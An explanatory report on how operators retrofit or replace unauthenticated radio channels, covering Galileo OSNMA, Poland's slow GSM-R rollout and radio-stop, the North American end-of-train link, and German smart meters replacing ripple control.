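In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization agreed to let ships carry VDES instead of AIS, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*. The change takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Singapore's port authority, MPA (2026). Switching is voluntary, and carrying VDES equipment does not guarantee that messages are signed. As of October 2026, nothing authenticated the identity in an AIS report, according to *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026).

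### A retrofit that reached operation

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has added authentication to a broadcast that receivers worldwide were already using. The authentication service, OSNMA, became operational on 24 July 2025. Work on the design had begun by 2013, according to the European Commission (2025), so the retrofit took about 12 years even though one organisation controlled all the transmitters.

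OSNMA uses a version of TESLA to authenticate the navigation message, which contains the satellite orbit and clock data that a receiver needs to calculate its position. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* explains that the satellites send the tags and keys in previously reserved parts of the message. The service therefore needed no additional bandwidth, and older receivers continued to work. ADS-B has no comparable spare space in its 56-bit payload.

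Receivers need a public key but no secret one, so stealing a receiver does not help a forger. They also need a clock accurate to within 30 to 300 seconds, depending on how they use the service. This requirement is much looser than for an aircraft that changes its key every five seconds, and a receiver can meet it with a trusted time source other than the satellites.

Regulation helped create demand for OSNMA. Since December 2025, all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU have needed a tachograph (the device that records driving time) that supports it. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that Romania requires authenticated positioning on new patrol vessels, and that manufacturers are including OSNMA in timing equipment and chips for small devices. That account comes from the agency that runs the service and doesn't say how many receivers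 are in use. Aviation is further behind. The Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* describes OSNMA's inclusion in standards for civil aircraft receivers as a first step towards adoption.

OSNMA can help a receiver detect false satellite signals before an aircraft or ship reports the wrong position, which signed ADS-B or AIS reports cannot do.

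OSNMA cannot detect every false signal, because it authenticates only the message a signal carries, while a receiver also uses the signals' arrival times to calculate its position. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains that a replay with false timing can therefore pass the check and still give the receiver a wrong position. The European agency responds that the changing tags make the signals unpredictable and so harder to replay. Both points are correct, because a forger can no longer prepare the whole signal in advance but can still replay genuine messages as they arrive.

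Galileo is testing a second service to close this gap by authenticating the signal that receivers use for timing. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* says internal tests with satellites began in December 2025, and in July 2026 the agency still described the service as a future addition. Users will have to download data from the internet to use it, which may be difficult for a ship in mid-ocean. OSNMA does not yet cover GPS, so a receiver that combines Galileo and GPS still takes in unauthenticated data, and neither Galileo service protects against jamming.

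## Replacing the channel altogether

Owners who replace a channel can design authentication into the new one, without the limits on message length and computing power that hamper retrofits. But they have to keep the service going during the change, so old and new equipment usually run side by side for years.

Installing a secure channel doesn't remove the weakness until the old receivers are switched off. Suppose two railways each have ten lines and convert one a year to a secure radio. Both fit every train with both radios, because trains cross between converted and unconverted lines. One railway switches off the trains' old receivers while they are on converted lines, so after five years an attacker can use forged radio commands to stop trains on only half the network. The other spends just as much but leaves the old receivers on everywhere as a precaution, so after five years an attacker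 can still stop trains on all ten lines.

A railway could avoid this overlap by switching everything on the same day, as Poland planned to do. It would then have to wait until every line and every train was ready.

### Poland's move to GSM-R

GSM-R is a version of the GSM mobile phone system made for railways. It carries calls between drivers and dispatchers and data for ETCS, a European system that monitors a train's speed and stops it if the driver goes too fast. The network checks the SIM card in each radio, so a stranger with a cheap analogue transmitter cannot connect.

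Nokia won the main contract in spring 2018. Kinney (2018) reported the award on 3 April in *Nokia connecting nearly 14,000 kilometers of railroads in Poland*. The work was to take five years, with the EU paying most of the cost and the Polish state the rest, according to The Fast Mode's *Nokia Signs Largest-Ever GSM-R Contract with Polish Railway Operator*.

That October the government published its timetable in Ministerstwo Infrastruktury's *Suplement do Krajowego Planu Wdrażania Technicznej Specyfikacji Interoperacyjności „Sterowanie”* (2018). Construction was to finish by the end of 2023, and the whole network would switch from analogue radio to GSM-R on a "Day Zero" in 2024. The plan ruled out running the two systems in parallel.

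#### The trains

At the end of 2017, only 413 of 7,216 rail vehicles in Poland had GSM-R radios. In a survey by UTK, the rail regulator, train operators promised to equip another 2,211, including 990 new vehicles. Even if they kept every promise, only about a third of the fleet would have had the radios, though vehicles that stayed on lines without GSM-R would not need them.

UTK estimated the operators' costs at about 194 million zlotys, including portable radios for 11,000 staff. That is less than a tenth of the 2.2 billion zloty value of the network contracts. But an operator that fitted the radios early would benefit little until the network opened, and the ministry admitted that operators had shown little interest.

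The ministry planned to subsidise the operators from funds it did not control, and the operators could not get the money. NIK, the state audit office, found in *Realizacja Krajowego Programu Kolejowego w zakresie budowy systemów ERTMS/ETCS na liniach kolejowych* (2023) that they had equipped 2,021 of 4,544 vehicles, or about 45 per cent. NIK evidently counted the fleet differently from UTK, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. In October 2024 the European Commission approved Polish state aid for fitting trains with GSM-R and ETCS (Komisja Europejska, *Zatwierdzenie pomocy państwa zgodnie z art. 107 i 108 Traktatu*, 2024).

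#### The masts

The network fell behind much earlier. In spring 2021, inspectors checking the project's EU funding found that the contractor had building permits for only 527 of about 1,300 planned radio sites. Their findings, *Informacje do zamieszczenia w BIP*, already describe a serious risk to Day Zero. According to NIK, the contractor had completed 51 of 1,397 sites by the end of January 2022, although it had laid three-quarters of the cable.

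Most of the causes that NIK identified were unrelated to radio technology. PKP PLK, the track company, had to halt work on about 900 km of line because it clashed with other construction projects. Sixty-three plots of land also had no entry in the land register, which made it hard to get permission to build on them.

| Forecast made | By | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Infrastructure ministry | End of 2023, with the switch in 2024 |
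| December 2020 | Contractor | November 2023 |
| By mid-2022 | PKP PLK | End of 2024 |
| May 2022 | Contractor | April 2026 |
| January 2025 | Infrastructure ministry | No date possible |

Between December 2020 and May 2022, a period of 17 months, the contractor's own forecast slipped by 28 months.

PKP PLK and the contractor blamed each other for the delays. In a letter to a railway business group, PKP PLK (2024) cited the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but also said the contractor had kept creating difficulties instead of looking for solutions. The pandemic is a weak excuse for the early delays, because PKP PLK told the inspectors in 2021 that the pandemic's effect on the project was negligible. NIK put much of the blame on PKP PLK's poor preparation. PKP PLK and the contractor entered mediation over the scope of the work and the deadline.

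#### Whether radio-stop is still on

GSM-R went into full operation on the first lines, around Warsaw and Gdańsk, on 14 December 2025. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced a second group for March 2026, which would bring the total to about 1,500 km, roughly 11 per cent of the planned 14,000 km. PKP PLK gave up on Day Zero by opening the lines in stages, so the network now runs both systems.

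Radio-stop was almost certainly still active on most of the Polish network in late 2026. In a reply to a member of parliament, Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025) wrote that a complete switch-off would be possible only once GSM-R was running. PKP PLK did not announce whether it was turning off the analogue radio, even on the converted lines.

Much construction also remains. In June 2026 PKP PLK invited bids for a second phase, described in its *Zaprojektowanie i wykonanie infrastruktury* (2026). The contractors will have 24 months and up to 598 million zlotys to build new radio sites and cable routes and finish work that others started. Telecompaper's *Polish railway carrier PKP PLK gets 9 bids for contract* gives the value as 735 million, the same sum with VAT. If the work starts around the end of 2026, it will last until late 2028 at the earliest. If PKP PLK instead kept opening 1,500 km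 a year, the remaining 12,500 km would take more than eight years.

Some analogue radio will outlast even that. GSM-R lacks the capacity for shunting, the movement of wagons around yards, so the 2018 plan leaves shunting on the analogue system indefinitely. The plan was also for GSM-R radios to use the public mobile networks on about 4,000 km of quieter lines. PKP PLK dropped this because the phone companies could not provide the railway functions and were planning to shut down GSM. In December 2021 it proposed keeping analogue radio on those lines. Any train that uses those lines will still need an analogue radio, and a radio-stop signal will still stop the train if that radio responds to it.

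### What the new radio does not do

GSM-R's emergency call alerts drivers, who then have to brake their trains themselves. Pawlik (2018), in *Wyzwania eksploatacyjne przejścia od radia analogowego do radia cyfrowego*, a presentation at Poland's Railway Institute, explains that automatic braking will disappear when the analogue radio is withdrawn.

The engineers who wrote the European specifications considered automatic braking and rejected it. It can stop a train in a tunnel or on a bridge, where passengers may be in more danger. It also disrupts traffic, and it would have required modifying locomotives across Europe and having each type approved again. The emergency call can spread into neighbouring radio cells, up to 40 or 50 km away, so automatic braking might stop many trains far from the danger.

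ETCS fills part of the gap by braking automatically when a driver ignores a speed limit. But it does not detect a lorry that has just stalled on a level crossing, so a dispatcher would have to rely on the driver hearing the call and reacting.

Pawlik proposed a successor called Radiostop 2.0. Each train would carry a unit that tracks its location and receives commands over GSM-R, and dispatchers could brake every train within a chosen area. The system would not brake trains on bridges or in tunnels. Pawlik's timetable scheduled a pilot for 2020 and the end of analogue radio for 2023 or 2024. In its 2018 plan, the government also promised a new way to brake all the trains in an area, but it is unclear whether anyone has built one.

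The change therefore sacrifices some safety as well as costing money. False signals have mostly caused short delays, while radio-stop has prevented dozens of accidents. A railway that gave up automatic braking to end the false signals could end up less safe, unless ETCS prevented enough other accidents to compensate.

### A replacement with its own successor

Europe is preparing to replace GSM-R with FRMCS, a system based on 5G. Instytut Kolejnictwa's *Zmiany w TSI CCS w zakresie łączności radiowej* (2023) notes that the EU's 2023 technical rules cover both introducing FRMCS and switching off GSM-R. European railways generally expect to make the change during the 2030s.

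This weakens the case for spending so much on GSM-R. Railway Pro's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line* puts the value of the whole project at over 3 billion zlotys, or about €710 million. If Poland finished at the end of 2028 and switched GSM-R off at the end of 2035, it would pay about 430 million zlotys for each year of full service, compared with 150 million a year over a 20-year life.

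The calculation is too harsh, though, because FRMCS can reuse much of what the money buys. Masts, power connections, building permits and 10,100 km of optical cable do not become obsolete with the radio, and they caused most of the delay. FRMCS may still need additional sites.

Waiting would also have postponed faster trains. The railway needs GSM-R to run trains at 250 km/h under ETCS on the Central Railway Line, which runs from near Warsaw towards Kraków and Katowice. netTG.pl's *PLK zakończyły testy łączności GSM-R na CMK* (2026) reports that PKP PLK had successfully tested the radio there by late October, and that the higher speed could shorten some journeys by up to 25 minutes. Tests of ETCS come next.

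GSM-R is also less secure than its 5G successor. A GSM network authenticates the radio's SIM card, but the radio does not authenticate the network, as it does in 5G. GSM-R still keeps out the pranksters who can imitate radio-stop, so this weakness is a poor reason to keep the old radio-stop system for another decade.

A cheaper option was to use the public mobile networks. In *Study of the possibility of using transmission in the LTE system*, Chrzan (2021) measured how long encrypted messages took to travel over public 4G on the Central Railway Line, and concluded that the only obstacle was gaps in coverage, which better planning could close. The tests are only a first step, because they ran on ordinary computers not connected to real signalling equipment. Poland's failed attempt to use public GSM on its quieter lines also shows the risk of depending on phone companies, which can retire a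 network long before the railway is ready.

### The end-of-train replacement in North America

In May 2025 the Association of American Railroads (AAR) announced that it would begin replacing the end-of-train radio link in 2026, according to CyberInsider. The new link uses the IEEE 802.16t standard in a mode that lets two devices communicate directly, which freight trains need because they spend hours far from any base station.

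CyberInsider reports more than 75,000 devices in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Neil Smith, the researcher who reported the flaw in 2012, estimates that replacing them will take five to seven years and cost $7 billion to $10 billion. That would mean replacing roughly 11,000 to 15,000 devices a year, or 40 to 60 every working day.

Smith's cost estimate works out to between $93,000 and $133,000 for each of 75,000 devices, which looks high for a radio and a brake valve. It may include installation, testing and taking trains out of service, but no breakdown is public. The AAR could make a better estimate than Smith, who doesn't run a railway, but it does not appear to have published one.

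The official statements are also vaguer than a 2026 start implies. In the latest version of its advisory, from September 2025, CISA wrote only that the AAR was "pursuing new equipment and protocols" and that its standards committees were looking into ways to reduce the risk. Chris Butera of CISA told CyberInsider that changing the protocol was "currently underway". It is unclear whether any railway had begun installing the new equipment by December 2026.

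A replacement link would protect a train only if both the locomotive and the rear device used it. If railways have replaced half of each and pair them at random, only a quarter of trains have two new devices. If they have replaced 90 per cent of each, the share is 81 per cent. Railways can protect more trains by matching new locomotive devices with new rear devices, but this gets harder when one company's locomotive picks up another company's train.

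New rear devices will probably have to accept the old messages in the meantime, and a railway gains no protection from fake brake commands until it turns off that option. The companies will also need a shared way to issue keys.

### Germany's smart meters

Germany is replacing radio ripple control indirectly, through its electricity meters. A 2016 law required many customers to have smart-meter systems, and a 2023 law set installation targets for the mandatory sites. The targets were 20 per cent by the end of 2025 and 95 per cent by the end of 2030 for most sites, with later dates for the largest.

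Each system has a gateway with an encrypted and authenticated link to the energy company. A separate control box can reduce a solar plant's output or switch a heat pump, as a ripple-control receiver does. A forger with a longwave transmitter could not send it commands, though an intruder in the energy company's computers still could.

These targets count meters, but installing a meter does not always mean removing a radio receiver. A solar plant may have a new gateway but no control box, so the old receiver still does the switching. Street lamps, including Hamburg's, also use ripple control. It is unclear how many of EFR's 1.35 million receivers the new systems have replaced, or when the company's transmitters will shut down.

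The old system needs only one radio broadcast, while the new one needs a working connection to each building, and many meters are in cellars with poor mobile reception. A grid company that has to shed load quickly may therefore want to keep the radio as a backup, but it would then still have a control channel that accepts unauthenticated commands.

### What forced each decision

| | Radio-stop in Poland | End-of-train device | Ripple control in Germany |
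|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | No single date, but PKP PLK was logging false signals by 2012 | 2005, by Smith's account | 2013 |
| Decision | 2018 | 2025 | 2016 |
| Years from warning to decision | At least 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Years from decision to completion | At least 10 | 6 to 8, from Smith's estimate | 14 for most of the meters, unclear for the radio |
| Cost | Over 3 billion zlotys (€710 million) | $7 billion to $10 billion, by Smith's estimate | No comparable figure |
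| Who pays | The EU and the Polish state, with train operators paying for part of the onboard equipment | Presumably the railways | Customers and grid companies |
| Main cause | EU rules | Ageing equipment and pressure from researchers | Energy law |

The costs are not directly comparable because Poland is building a national phone network that also supports faster trains, and German meters have many uses besides switching. Only the North American programme mainly addresses the vulnerable link, and its cost figures are the least certain.

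The three-year gap in Germany is also misleading, because nothing suggests that the 2016 law was passed in response to the warning. Legislators wanted to manage a grid with millions of solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars. Poland signed its GSM-R contract five years before the false signals of August 2023 made international news. The EU required GSM-R so that trains could cross borders, and it paid most of the bill. In both countries, better security was a by-product of a programme the government wanted for other reasons.

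In North America, no regulator ordered the change and there is no known attack. The AAR presents the new devices as ordinary modernisation, while CyberInsider credits renewed pressure from Smith. Both probably contributed, but the AAR had known about the flaw for 20 years by then, so warnings alone were evidently not enough.

Incidents in Poland did prompt action, but mostly temporary measures. In November 2023, three months after the Szczecin signals, the ministry told PKP PLK to act against false alarms and report every month. The minister later asked the defence ministry for help detecting the senders. In 2024 PKP PLK began replacing 500 old analogue radio sets with ones that can handle a modified radio-stop signal, which would be harder to imitate. It planned to start studying that signal in 2025. If the signal works, it could be used on lines where GSM-R is years away or will never be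 installed. But train operators would have to accept it, and every train on those lines would need a receiver that ignores the old signal.
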